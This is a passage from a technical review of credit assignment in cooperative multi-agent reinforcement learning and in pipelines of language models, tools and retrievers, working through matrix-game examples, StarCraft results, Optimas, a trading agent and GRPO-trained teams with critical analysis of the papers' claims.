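The best outcome requires both agents to choose A, but if only one does, the team's reward is −12. If both agents explore at random, with equal odds for each action, the average reward is −5.33 for A and −4 each for B and C. An additive rule gives each action a single value regardless of the partner's action, so it can at best reproduce these averages. The additive values that fit the nine rewards most closely are −6.22 for two As, −4.89 for one A, and −3.56 for none, so both agents avoid A.

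When Son and colleagues trained VDN for 20,000 steps of random exploration, it valued the outcome worth 8 at −5.42, the lowest of all nine. The agents settled on C and B, which earn 0. QMIX did no better, valuing all five outcomes that include an A at −8.08 and the other four at about 0. Once both agents rank A lowest, a monotonic rule can't value both choosing A above only one choosing it, so the closest fit gives all five outcomes their average reward of −8.

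Son and colleagues blame QMIX's failure on its monotonic form, but that form does allow a correct solution to this game. Suppose both agents rank A highest, and the rule gives 8 when both choose A and −6 otherwise. This rule is monotonic, and its squared errors total 288. QMIX instead learned a pattern of −8s and 0s, whose squared errors total 320, so it settled on a worse fit than it could have represented.

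Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, made the game harder by raising the reward for two Bs or two Cs from 0 to 6. With that change, any monotonic rule under which both agents rank A highest has a total squared error of at least 486, while a rule under which both rank it lowest can reach 344. Even a perfectly trained QMIX would therefore lead the agents away from the best outcome.

### QTRAN and QPLEX

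QTRAN keeps the sum but stops requiring it to match the joint value everywhere. If $\bar u$ is the joint action made up of the agents' individual favourites, the agents' values must satisfy

$$\sum_i Q_i(u_i) - Q(u) + V \;\begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } u = \bar u,\\ \ge 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where V is a correction for what the agents can't see, and is zero if they can see everything. The sum has to be right for the favoured joint action and may be too high for any other. A separate network learns the joint value itself, and training penalises violations of the two conditions.

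In the three-by-three game, QTRAN gave A a value of 3.84 for agent 1 and 4.16 for agent 2, which add up to exactly 8, and both agents chose A. When agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B, the values add up to 6.13, but the team earns −12. The solution meets the individual-global-max condition but is not aligned. If agent 2 chooses B, switching from B to A raises agent 1's own value from −2.06 to 3.84 but lowers the team's reward from 0 to −12. No value function that depends only on agent 1's own action could avoid this, because A is agent 1's best action when agent 2 chooses A but its worst when agent 2 chooses B.

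Son and colleagues also tested teams of two or four predators, which earned a reward of 1 when at least two of them caught a prey together and received a penalty when one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, predators trained with VDN or QMIX learned to run away from the prey. With four predators and the largest penalty, 1.5, QTRAN's basic version never reached a positive score, but a version with a stricter condition kept improving. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that QTRAN's theory is often misread. The proofs show that the method satisfies the individual-global-max condition, but not that it can represent every joint value for which suitable agent values exist.

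Wang and colleagues claim this broader result for QPLEX. Their method splits each agent's value into $V_i$, the value of its best action, and an advantage $A_i(u_i) = Q_i(u_i) - V_i$, which is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. The joint value is then

$$Q(u) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_i \lambda_i(u)\, A_i(u_i), \qquad \lambda_i(u) > 0.$$

Since the weights are positive, the joint value is highest when every agent takes its own best action. The formula is flexible because the weights can depend on every agent's action. In the three-by-three game, let the two $V_i$ add up to 8, and let B and C have an advantage of −1 for each agent. If one agent chooses A and the other B, a weight of 20 on the advantage of the agent that chose B gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both choose B, weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. With weights chosen this way, the formula reproduces the game exactly. Wang and colleagues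 prove that QPLEX can represent every joint value compatible with the condition, provided its networks can approximate any function.

This flexibility makes the agents' values less useful as a measure of credit. The same advantage of −1 corresponds to a loss of 20 in one case and 4 in the other, so a developer can use an agent's value to see which action is best but not how much the agent contributed.

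### Results in StarCraft

Researchers compared these methods mainly on small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each unit. *QMIX* used six maps with equal armies, ranging from three marines to nine mixed units a side, and rewarded the whole team for the total damage it dealt. Later work added unequal battles and made many of these maps part of a standard benchmark, the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.

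Wang and colleagues ran QPLEX and six other methods on 17 maps with 2 to 27 agents, using six random seeds. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over all maps, was at least ten percentage points higher than any other method's. It was clearly the best method on as many as eight maps and fell behind on two. Later in training, it was clearly the best on only five, partly because other methods were also winning almost every battle on the easy maps.

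Solving a matrix game was a poor guide to success in larger tasks. QTRAN solved both matrix games but came last in StarCraft. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause is its penalties, which discourage violations of the individual-global-max condition but don't rule them out. In StarCraft, the agents gather most of their experience by taking the actions they individually rate highest, so if those actions don't combine well, the training data is poor too. Weighted QMIX, a variant that gives more weight to good joint actions during training, also solved the harder matrix game but performed about as well as plain QMIX across the 17 maps.

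Restrictive forms can also make the learned values diverge, as Wang and colleagues showed with two agents, two situations and a single source of reward. Under random exploration, the values learned by VDN and QMIX grew without limit, while those of QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX converged. A developer who read the diverging values as credit would have badly misjudged each agent's contribution.

### COMA's counterfactual baseline

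COMA, short for counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, assigns credit explicitly instead of decomposing the joint value. During training, a central critic estimates the joint value of whatever the agents do. Agent i's credit is the difference between that estimate and what the critic would have expected if the agent had drawn its action again from its own policy $\pi_i$ while the others kept theirs:

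$$C_i(u) = Q(u) - \sum_{u_i'} \pi_i(u_i')\, Q(u_i', u_{-i}).$$

This is removal credit with the agent's average behaviour as the default, the same idea as Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility. COMA doesn't need to rerun the game because the critic supplies the counterfactual values. As with other forms of removal credit, the credits are aligned, in this case with the critic's estimate, but they don't generally add up.

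If both agents in the three-by-three game choose at random and happen to choose A, the team's reward is 8. With agent 2 choosing A, agent 1's expected reward from a random choice is −5.33, so its credit is 8 + 5.33 = 13.33. Agent 2's credit is the same. The two credits add up to 26.67, although the team's reward is only 12.44 above its average of −4.44.

COMA doesn't prevent the bad outcome either. When agent 1 chooses A and agent 2 chooses B or C, agent 1's credit is −8. Averaged over agent 2's three choices, agent 1's credit is −0.89 for A and +0.44 for B, so training still pushes both agents away from A. A becomes the better choice only when the partner chooses it more than 3/8 of the time, and a partner playing at random chooses it 1/3 of the time. Li and colleagues make the related criticism that COMA compares an action with alternatives around the team's current behaviour instead of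 the best behaviour, so its updates may not lead to the best joint policy.

### MAPPO and the shared advantage

MAPPO (multi-agent PPO) applies PPO, the standard policy-gradient method, to each agent without assigning separate credit. A central critic predicts the team's return from the full state, and every agent trains on the same advantage, which is how much better the team did than the critic predicted. The critic reduces noise but does not identify which agent was responsible for the result. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* that this simple method matched or beat value decomposition on many tasks, including StarCraft battles.

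The result fits the theory that noise is the main weakness of a shared reward. In a simulator, a small team can play enough games to average out much of that noise. Separate credit could still be useful when runs are expensive or teams are large.

In *Cooperative Game-Theoretic Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via the Core*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2025) call MAPPO a widely used baseline and compare their method with it and with HAPPO, a relative that updates the agents one after another. Li and colleagues instead compare theirs with VDN, QMIX, weighted QMIX and SHAQ, which bases Q-learning on the Shapley value. The two StarCraft comparisons have no baselines in common, so together they can't show whether MAPPO still matches the best decomposition methods.

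### Training with the nucleolus

Li and colleagues designed their method for tasks that a team can split into subtasks, such as attacking several enemies at once. They want every group of agents to receive enough credit for what it could achieve by itself. Their method is based on the nucleolus, which keeps the largest excess, or shortfall in a group's credit, as small as possible. For a group C in situation s, the excess is

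$$e(C) = \max_{u_C} V(s, u_C) - \sum_{i \in C} Q_i(s, u_i).$$

V is a network that estimates a group's value from the situation and its members' actions, with placeholders for the other agents' actions. Training adds the largest excess, scaled by a multiplier, to the learning target, which pushes the agents' values up when some group has too little.

The approximation differs from the definition in three ways. Training penalises only the largest excess, so it carries out the first step of the nucleolus but omits the later ones that make the division unique. The added term can make the agents' values total more than the reward the team will earn, although the definition requires them to add up to the joint value. V learns from the whole team's reward, and no group ever plays without its partners, so training gives no direct evidence of what a group could achieve alone.

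The method did very well in the experiments. Li and colleagues describe approximately these final win rates on six StarCraft maps.

| Map | Nucleolus | VDN | QMIX | Weighted QMIX | SHAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (easy) | nearly 100% | 85% | 80% | nearly 100% | 45% |
| 2c_vs_64zg | nearly 100% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| 3s_vs_5z | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | at most 60% |
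| 5m_vs_6m | nearly 100% | at most 40% | nearly 100% | at most 40% | 70% |
| 8m_vs_9m | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| corridor (very hard) | over 90% | 80% | at most 20% | at most 20% | at most 20% |

The gains were largest on 8m_vs_9m, where eight marines face nine, and small or absent on some other maps. The table also shows that a more flexible form does not guarantee better results. VDN, the most restrictive method, beat QMIX by a wide margin on the hardest map but lost to it by a wide margin on 5m_vs_6m. In a separate test with eight predators hunting four prey, the nucleolus method learned quickly, but QMIX achieved the best final performance.

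Li and colleagues illustrated battles on three maps to show that useful groups had formed. In one, a single unit drew the enemy's fire while two others attacked, and the survivors then regrouped. These tactics are sensible, but good players would use them under any credit rule. Li and colleagues don't report the largest excess after training, so their results support the method as a way to win battles but don't show that it gave each group the credit it was due.

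### Training with the core

Ji and colleagues impose a relaxed version of the core, the set of divisions that give every group at least its own score. Their method, CORA, divides the advantage of a joint action among the agents. A group's own advantage is the return expected if its members take their chosen actions while the others follow their usual policies, minus the return expected if everyone follows their usual policy:

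$$A_C = \mathbb{E}_{u_{-C} \sim \pi}\big[Q(u_C, u_{-C})\big] - V(s).$$

If $x_i$ is agent i's share and $A_N$ is the whole team's advantage, the shares must satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = A_N, \qquad \sum_{i \in C} x_i \ge A_C - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every group } C.$$

The slack ε ≥ 0 is needed because the exact core may be empty. At each step, an optimiser chooses shares that minimise the slack plus a small penalty for unequal shares. The penalty is there to stop one agent from receiving everything.

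In a two-agent example from Ji and colleagues, agent 1 tries an action that would improve the return by 5 if its partner behaved as usual. Agent 2 tries one that would lower it by 5, and the two actions together also lower it by 5. MAPPO would give both agents −5, which would discourage agent 1's promising action. CORA gives agent 1 a share of 2.5 and agent 2 −7.5, with a slack of 2.5.

The shares add up to −5, but agent 1 is rewarded even though the run went badly. This is by design, because CORA judges an action partly by how well that action would do with partners who behave as usual. The shares are therefore not strictly aligned with the result of the run.

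The constraints also imply a cap, which appears in one of Ji and colleagues' proofs. Applying the inequality to everyone except agent i gives

$$x_i \le A_N - A_{N \setminus \{i\}} + \varepsilon.$$

Without the slack, the right-hand side is COMA's credit for agent i. In the example, COMA would give agent 1 a credit of 0 and agent 2 a credit of −10. These caps total −10, but the shares must total −5, so each share has to exceed its cap by 2.5. The slack therefore measures how far the method departs from the limit it is meant to impose.

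Protecting promising actions doesn't help when an action is good only in combination with another agent's action. In the three-by-three game with random play and exact values, CORA gives agent 1 a share of 6.22 when both agents choose A and −4.44 when only agent 1 does. Agent 1's average credit for A is −0.89, the same as under COMA.

CORA estimates the groups' advantages using two critics that predict the joint value, and takes the lower prediction to avoid overrating untested actions. It samples 16 or 64 possible sets of actions for the agents outside the group. It checks only about half of the possible groups, or 127 for a team of eight and over 67 million for a team of 27. Ji and colleagues prove that with enough sampled groups, the shares will probably satisfy the constraint for most of the groups left out. In a five-agent test, sampling 10 or 15 of the 30 possible groups was enough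 for competitive results.

CORA learned faster than MAPPO and HAPPO and won more often on all five StarCraft maps, with eight runs per method. It also earned higher returns in three football tasks and in four of five tasks where several agents control parts of one simulated body. HAPPO was slightly better in the fifth. Ji and colleagues present these gains as learning curves. The comparison with MAPPO is informative because it tests separate credit against a strong shared-credit method, but CORA also trains two extra critics.

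Ji and colleagues checked how often the shares violate the constraints, but only on randomly generated advantages for seven agents. Using fewer groups increased the violations slightly and saved a lot of computing time. This check tests the optimiser but not the critics that supply the advantages in a real task. If a critic overestimates a group's advantage, the optimiser can satisfy every constraint and still give that group too large a share. Zhang, writing about language models, points out that a critic's estimates are only a proxy for credit until someone calibrates them against actual interventions. This calibration would be fairly easy in a simulator, because a researcher can return to a saved state, let the agents outside a group act as usual, and compare the group's average result with the critic's prediction.

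## Experiments on pipelines of language models, tools and retrievers

The agents in the StarCraft experiments were similar enough to learn by the same method, but the parts of a question-answering pipeline are more varied. A developer might improve the planner by rewording its prompt, the retriever by changing how many passages it returns, and the writer by retraining its weights. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of methods for such pipelines, calls these pipelines compound AI systems. No single gradient can improve all the parts of such a system. Policy gradients could train the writer's weights, but they wouldn't show the developer how to reword the planner's prompt.

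### How Optimas learns a reward for each module

*OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) gives each adjustable module a local reward function $r_i(x_i, y_i)$, which scores the module's output $y_i$ for the input $x_i$. The functions share one language model, Llama 3 8B, and each has its own small layer that turns the model's representation of the text into a score. Any optimiser can use that score, whether it searches for prompts, trains weights or tries out settings.

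A local reward function is aligned if, for any two outputs y and y′ that the module could produce from the same input,

$$r_i(x_i, y) \ge r_i(x_i, y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[G \mid y] \ge \mathbb{E}[G \mid y'].$$

The expected values are averages over the random behaviour of the downstream modules. Because of the "or equal" signs, a constant reward no longer qualifies unless all outputs are equally good, so the property is closer to Wolpert and Tumer's factored rewards than to the looser definition of alignment.

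To train the planner's local reward function, the developer samples two plans for the same question and runs the retriever and the writer from each of them. If the first plan leads to an average score of 0.8 and the second to 0.5, the first becomes the preferred output $y^+$ and the second the rejected output $y^-$. Training then minimises a ranking loss, averaged over many such pairs:

$$L_i = -\log \sigma\big(r_i(x_i, y^+) - r_i(x_i, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

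If the function gives the better plan a reward of 2 and the worse plan a reward of 1, the loss is 0.31. If it swaps the rewards, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to both doesn't change it.

In each round of optimisation, the developer chooses a module at random. For a prompt, the developer generates three candidates and picks the one with the highest average local reward. For a model with trainable weights, PPO raises the local reward in a few small steps. For a choice between models or settings, the developer samples an option, with higher probabilities for those with higher local rewards. The whole system then runs on 20 validation examples, and the developer keeps the change only if the system reward is higher than before.

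An accepted change can make the other modules' local rewards wrong. A retrained writer may need a different kind of plan, and a new planner may send the writer inputs that its local reward function was not trained on. The developer therefore collects a small batch of new pairs after each accepted change, mixes them with older pairs, and trains the local reward functions a little further.

Local rewards can guide each module's training, but developers can't use them to divide credit or payment among modules. The method doesn't require local rewards to add up to the system reward, and it doesn't cap any module's share. Even if every local reward equalled the expected system reward, three modules in a system that scores 0.90 would receive 2.70 in total. Local rewards also have no fixed zero point, so a writer with an average of 2 doesn't necessarily contribute more than a retriever with an average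 of 1.

### What the theorems promise

Wu and colleagues prove that the ideal local reward function is aligned. They assume that preference labels are noisy and that the probability of preferring y to y′ is σ(αd), where d is the difference in expected system reward and α is a positive constant. With α = 10, for example, the label would be right 73% of the time when two plans differ by 0.1 and 95% of the time when they differ by 0.3. The function that minimises the ranking loss is then α times the expected system reward, plus a constant that may depend on the input. In effect, each module trains on a prediction of the shared reward that averages over the randomness in the downstream modules.

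They also argue that raising a module's average local reward can't lower the average system reward. Their proof assumes that if the average local reward rises, the local reward rises on almost every input, which doesn't follow. Suppose a new prompt raises the writer's local reward by 5 on one question and lowers it by 1 on another, while the system reward rises by 0.1 on the first and falls by 0.5 on the second. The local reward ranks the outputs correctly for both questions, and its average rises by 2, but the average system reward falls by 0.2. The ideal function rules this out because its differences are proportional to differences in system reward, but a function that only gets the rankings right does not. The prompt search chooses prompts by their average local reward, so it is open to this error.

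The convergence theorem guarantees a configuration that no single module can improve while the others stay fixed. It mainly assumes that the continuous settings stay within a closed and bounded set, and that each module has exactly one best setting for any given settings of the others. The proof also assumes that the search in every round is complete and finds this best setting. Each change then strictly improves the system, and since there are finitely many discrete choices, they must eventually stop changing. An existing theorem about optimising one variable at a time covers the remaining continuous settings.

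Real pipelines don't meet these conditions exactly. Two differently worded prompts can easily get the same score, and a search through three candidates rarely finds the best possible prompt. Even when the conditions hold, the system may settle on a poor combination, like the planner and retriever that both use keywords. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't guarantee a global optimum.

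### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues built one system for each of five tasks. The Amazon system predicts which product a shopper will choose next. The PubMedQA system answers medical research questions with yes, no or maybe, and the STaRK-Prime system finds items in a biomedical knowledge base. The HotpotQA system answers the kind of multi-document questions that Liu used, and the BigCodeBench system writes a program, generates tests for it and revises it.

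The experiments compared Optimas with several other optimisers. DSPy searches for prompts that work well together, and TextGrad revises prompts using a language model's written criticism. LLMSelector, from *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), uses a language model to diagnose each module's performance and choose a better model for it. REINFORCE trains modules directly on the system reward. LLMSelector and REINFORCE were each applicable to only one task. In the table, system scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last column gives the share of output pairs that the local rewards ordered correctly.

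| Task | What Optimas adjusts | Unoptimised | Best other optimiser | Optimas | Pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Weights of two small models, one prompt | 21.21 | 21.89 (REINFORCE) | 24.24 | 84.93% |
| PubMedQA | Two model choices, two prompts | 57.46 | 67.93 (LLMSelector) | 69.13 | 65.28% |
| STaRK-Prime | Two prompts, two weights for combining scores | 40.73 | 41.40 (DSPy) | 50.54 | 76.64% |
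| HotpotQA | Four prompts, number of passages | 33.80 | 44.90 (DSPy) | 50.48 | 72.40% |
| BigCodeBench | Three prompts | 36.67 | 35.71 (TextGrad) | 38.92 | 90.57% |

Wu and colleagues report an average relative gain of 11.92% over the best baseline, but they didn't use the strongest baseline in their results for two of the five gains in this average. The 14.3% gain for Amazon is over the unoptimised system. REINFORCE did better than that system, and the gain over REINFORCE is 10.7%. The 9.0% gain for BigCodeBench is over TextGrad, but the unoptimised system did better there, and the gain over that system is 6.1%. With these two corrections, the average is 10.6%.

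Some of the differences also rest on very few test cases. The Amazon test set has 99 shoppers, so the advantage over REINFORCE is two or three correct predictions. On BigCodeBench, which has 70 test tasks, the advantage over the unoptimised system is between one and two programs. The gains on STaRK-Prime and HotpotQA are much larger, at 9.1 and 5.6 points over the best rival, but those test sets also have only about 100 questions each.

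The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better credit assignment, because Optimas could adjust parts of the system that the other methods couldn't. On Amazon, DSPy and TextGrad changed only the final module's prompt. The REINFORCE baseline comes closest to testing a shared reward, since it trained the system's two small models on the system reward alone. It gained less than Optimas and used more than three times as much data, but Optimas also tuned the final prompt and trained the two models with a different algorithm.

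The local rewards ordered 77.96% of output pairs correctly on average. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge with 20 worked examples, scored 49.52%, about the same as guessing. But the accuracy of the local rewards doesn't explain which systems improved most. BigCodeBench had the highest accuracy and the smallest gain over the unoptimised system, while PubMedQA had the lowest accuracy and gained 20%. PubMedQA may have had more room for improvement, since LLMSelector achieved almost the same result there just by choosing better models.

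Wu and colleagues optimised one module of the Amazon system and one of the HotpotQA system, using local reward functions of varying accuracy. Within each system, the more accurate functions generally led to higher system rewards.

A local reward is also limited by the quality of the system reward it is learned from. On HotpotQA, the system reward was F1, a word-overlap score that penalises extra words. The local reward function came to score short answers higher, and the optimised prompt explicitly limited the length of the module's output. Some of the large gain on that task may therefore have come from shorter answers rather than more accurate ones.

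### How much the validation check contributes

Optimas uses local rewards to propose changes and keeps only those that pass a validation check. It was the only method that improved all five systems. The check could account for much of that consistency, because even random changes would seldom make a system worse if a reliable test rejected the harmful ones. Wu and colleagues didn't run Optimas without the check, or keep the check and choose changes at random. Either experiment would have shown how much the local rewards contribute.

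A check on 20 examples is noisy. Suppose a new prompt changes the result on 4 of the 20, and each change is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The new prompt is no better than the old one, but it passes if at least 3 of the 4 changes are gains, which happens 31% of the time. If each change had a 60% chance of being a loss, the prompt would still pass 18% of the time.

The reported gains are consistent with some changes having passed validation by luck. Optimas improved the system reward by an average of 41.7% on the validation sets. On the test sets, it improved on the unoptimised systems by an average of 22.8%, and even the three most improved systems averaged 31%. A gap like this is normal when a method repeatedly uses the same small sample to choose among changes.

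TextGrad and DSPy used the same 20 validation examples to select their best prompts, yet TextGrad scored below the unoptimised system on four tasks and DSPy on two. A validation set alone therefore didn't make these methods reliable, which suggests that the local rewards contribute something. The comparison is imperfect because Optimas rejects any change that doesn't beat the current system, whereas the other methods may have had to choose among their new prompts.

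Smaller experiments on HotpotQA raise further doubts about consistency. The final F1 scores were 28.2, 19.5, 29.7 and 24.1 with 3, 5, 7 and 10 candidate prompts per round, respectively. These scores show no clear trend, so chance probably explains much of the variation. All four are also below the unoptimised system's 33.80 in the main comparison, so the setups presumably differed.

The local rewards have a clearer advantage in computation, because a developer can score many candidates without running the whole system each time. Optimas used the equivalent of about 710 full system runs per task, compared with roughly 800 for TextGrad and DSPy, while adjusting more parts. LLMSelector needed 2,800 runs on its one task. But using fewer runs may make the labels noisier. The estimate for the Amazon system allows only one run for each of the two candidate outputs in a pair, so there are no repeated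 runs to average.

### Credit rules in a trading agent

The most direct comparison of credit rules in such a pipeline favoured the simplest one, uniform credit. Xu and colleagues based their case for it mainly on a test in which their agent AEL managed a portfolio of ten stocks. Of the test's 208 episodes, 140 were for training, 40 for validation and 28 for the final test. They measured success mainly by the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its variability, scaled to a year.

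In the standard version of AEL, the planner and the tools are fixed and only the use of memory adapts. The agent begins with five policies for retrieving past experience, such as recalling recent episodes or recalling nothing. It keeps a running estimate of how well each policy works and tends to choose the most promising. Under uniform credit, the chosen policy receives the episode's whole rescaled score.

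The main alternative blends three kinds of credit. Structural credit comes from the record of the run. For tools, it is the number of correct signals minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the total, and for memory it is the fraction of retrieved entries marked as useful. Counterfactual credit is removal credit, and Shapley credit uses all eight coalitions of the three modules. The blend and the resulting module reward are

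$$c_i = 0.2\,c_i^{\text{struct}} + 0.3\,c_i^{\text{counter}} + 0.5\,c_i^{\text{Shapley}}, \qquad r_i = 0.5\,G + 0.5\,c_i,$$

where G is the rescaled score and $r_i$ is clipped to the range from 0 to 1. If G is 0.7, the structural credit is 0.5 and the other two credits are 0.1, the blended credit is 0.18 and the module reward is 0.44. A second alternative asks a language model to assign the credit.

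The appendix describes additional results, some from before Xu and colleagues fixed errors in their credit code and some from after. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Results | Uniform credit | Language model's credit | Blended credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 2.13 | 1.49 | 1.04 |
| Appendix, before the fixes | 1.96 | 1.87 | 1.51 |
| Appendix, after the fixes | 2.13 | −0.53 | −0.07 |

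Uniform credit ranks first in every row, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain because the other two rules do far better in the main comparison than in the appendix, even though both use the corrected code. Xu and colleagues say that some of their published figures come from different experimental protocols, but they don't explain this particular discrepancy.

The results before the fixes depended heavily on chance. Across five random seeds, uniform credit beat blended credit by an average of 0.45, and about three quarters of that advantage came from a single seed. The language model's credit beat uniform credit on three of the five seeds but had a lower average because it did very badly on one of the others. With only 28 test episodes, some sizeable differences could be noise. For example, AEL's lead of 0.45 over a version without its reflection step was not statistically significant.

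Xu and colleagues attribute the failure of blended credit mainly to a lack of data. The agent calculated Shapley credit only every 80 episodes, so it had at most two estimates in the experiment, each based on a small and noisy sample. The language model could sometimes distinguish a wrong signal from a correct warning that the agent had ignored, but its judgements varied between readings.

The experiment is weaker evidence about Shapley or removal credit than its headline result suggests. Xu and colleagues tested the three kinds of credit only as a blend, so any one of them could have hurt performance. The structural part isn't aligned, because a policy can raise the useful fraction of what it retrieves without improving the agent's decisions. Only the memory policy was learning, so it had no other learner to share credit with, and the whole score was already an aligned reward for it. A more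 complicated rule could then help only by reducing noise, and with two Shapley estimates it was more likely to add noise.

Making more modules adapt didn't work well either. The agent's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.41 when it also learned which planner to use, and to 0.43 when it learned which tools to use. Xu and colleagues again blame the shortage of data, since each of the six planners had only about 35 episodes.

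### Credit from reading the run

Many prompt optimisers use a language model to read the record of a run and choose which module to change, rather than calculating credit. *Graph-based Target Back-Propagation for Context Adaptation in Multi-LLM Agentic Systems* (2026) criticises this approach because the reasoning behind the credit is a black box and therefore hard to control.

*Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents* (2026) uses a language model to assign blame for failures in a game-playing system with two modules, a descriptor and an agent. When the model was free to choose, it blamed the agent for about 81% of failures. When the researchers restricted it to the descriptor, it blamed the descriptor 92% of the time. This switch shows that the model could find a plausible fault in either module, though it isn't an error in itself, because the model was following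 instructions. The model's preference for blaming the agent also didn't reliably identify the better module to improve. With plain prompts, optimising only the agent led to a success rate of 58.2%, while optimising only the descriptor led to about 65%. With additional guidance, the agent was the better choice, at 75.2%.

Having a language model read the run may still be useful if many readings and further tests support the decision. LLMSelector relies on a language model's diagnoses and came close to Optimas on PubMedQA, where the prompted judge ordered 49.54% of output pairs correctly. Choosing one model for a module is easier than ranking two individual outputs, because errors can average out over many questions.

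Broader tests of prompt optimisation have also had mixed results. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49% of 72 optimisation runs on compound systems scored below a plain prompt without examples. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) tested a multi-agent version of GEPA, an optimiser that relies on a language model's reflections. Results ranged from a gain of 24.0 percentage points to a loss of 16.0, depending on the configuration, and optimisation became harder as teams grew. It was more promising when each agent had a clearly defined task with a verifiable result. Such tasks give the optimiser local evidence, so it relies less on inferring credit from the final score. These studies compare complete optimisers, so poor credit assignment is only one possible explanation for the failures.

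Shapley values have had better results as a guide to where developers should focus their effort. *ADOPT* (2025) uses them to decide how much optimisation each step of a pipeline receives, while a separate procedure decides how to change the step's prompt. It reports consistent improvements on five datasets. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) reports that combining modules with high Shapley values gave predictable gains. An inaccurate value does less harm here than as a training reward, because it may direct some optimisation to the wrong module but doesn't directly reward a module for getting worse.

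### Faults that lie between modules

Sometimes a pipeline fails because of what its modules pass to one another. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a four-stage pipeline that solves mathematics problems. They kept the model, stages, prompts and length limit the same, and changed only whether each stage still had access to the original problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, removing that access lowered one model's accuracy by 40.5 percentage points.

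Any credit based on coalition scores would depend on the same choice. If the writer in the question-answering system receives the original question, it can recover from a poor plan, so replacing the planner lowers the score only slightly. The planner matters much more if the writer receives only the plan. A developer who changes the connections therefore has to measure the modules' credit again, even if the modules stay the same.

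Bu and colleagues also tested where to repair a pipeline that loses information at a single connection between stages. For all seven models on both benchmarks, showing the original problem to the stage after the connection worked better than showing it to the stage before. On MATH-500, showing it to the earlier stage, which had left the information out, was worse than no repair for every model.

Bu and colleagues did reduce the loss with a different change to an earlier stage. They instructed the stage that lists the quantities in the problem to list the stated relationships between them as well, and the loss shrank for all nine models they tested on MATH-500. They had also hoped to use the kind of connection and the kind of receiving stage to predict where the loss would occur, but a held-out test refuted their rule. They now locate the loss by measuring one stage at a time.

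## Experiments that train teams of language models with separate rewards

When every module is a language model with trainable weights, a developer can train the whole team with reinforcement learning. Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which runs the team several times on the same question and compares the runs. If module i receives the reward $r_{i,k}$ in run k, its advantage in that run is

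$$A_{i,k} = \frac{r_{i,k} - \bar r_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average of the module's rewards over the group and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation. Training makes the module more likely to write what it wrote in runs with a positive advantage, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. The group average takes the place of PPO's critic.

Suppose four runs of the question-answering system score 1, 0, 0 and 1. With the shared reward, every module has advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A planner that received 20% of the reward would have the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 20%. Each module's advantages also sum to zero over the group, whatever its rewards sum to. It therefore makes no difference to GRPO whether the module rewards add up to the system reward, but it does matter whether they rank each module's runs correctly and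 how noisy they are.

Multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO) is the simplest way to apply GRPO to a team. Every model receives the shared reward, so all of them learn from the same comparison between the team's runs. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists MAGRPO among several team-training methods that often rely on shared rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classifies 51 works on language-model teams by type of reward. Ten used a shared reward alone, and 15 combined several types.

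### Free-riding under a shared reward

In Holmström's model, team members free-ride because they dislike effort. Language models have no comparable incentive to write less unless their training penalises writing text. A shared reward alone therefore doesn't encourage idleness, though it doesn't penalise it either as long as the rest of the team succeeds.

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found idle agents in ReMA, which trains two agents to solve mathematics problems together. A meta-thinking agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both agents are the same model with different prompts, and every turn in a run receives the same advantage, based on the final score. After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or only summarised what the meta-thinking agent had said.

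To measure an agent's influence, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one of the agent's messages and checked how much this changed the model's predictions for the next message. They measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero, while the meta-thinking agent's influence grew.

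A misleading message can have a lot of influence, so influence isn't the same as contribution. The team's accuracy also changed very little, falling from 75.0% before training to 74.4% after on the 500 problems of MATH-500, a difference of three problems. When Li and colleagues trained the same base model with their own version of ReMA, its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 75.4%, and three other models gained between 5.6 and 31.6 points. A shared reward can therefore train a team successfully, even if it sometimes leaves one agent with little to do.

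Zhang and colleagues blame the idleness mainly on the way ReMA's training divides each run's update by the number of turns, which is meant to avoid favouring long runs. Each turn counts for 1/2 in a successful run of two turns, but only 1/4 in a successful run of four. Training therefore reinforces the shorter run more strongly, which discourages longer collaboration, and runs with an idle agent tended to be shorter early in training. Zhang and colleagues add that training penalises a short failure less than a long one, but by their own formula it penalises the short failure more. Their explanation therefore holds only for successful runs.

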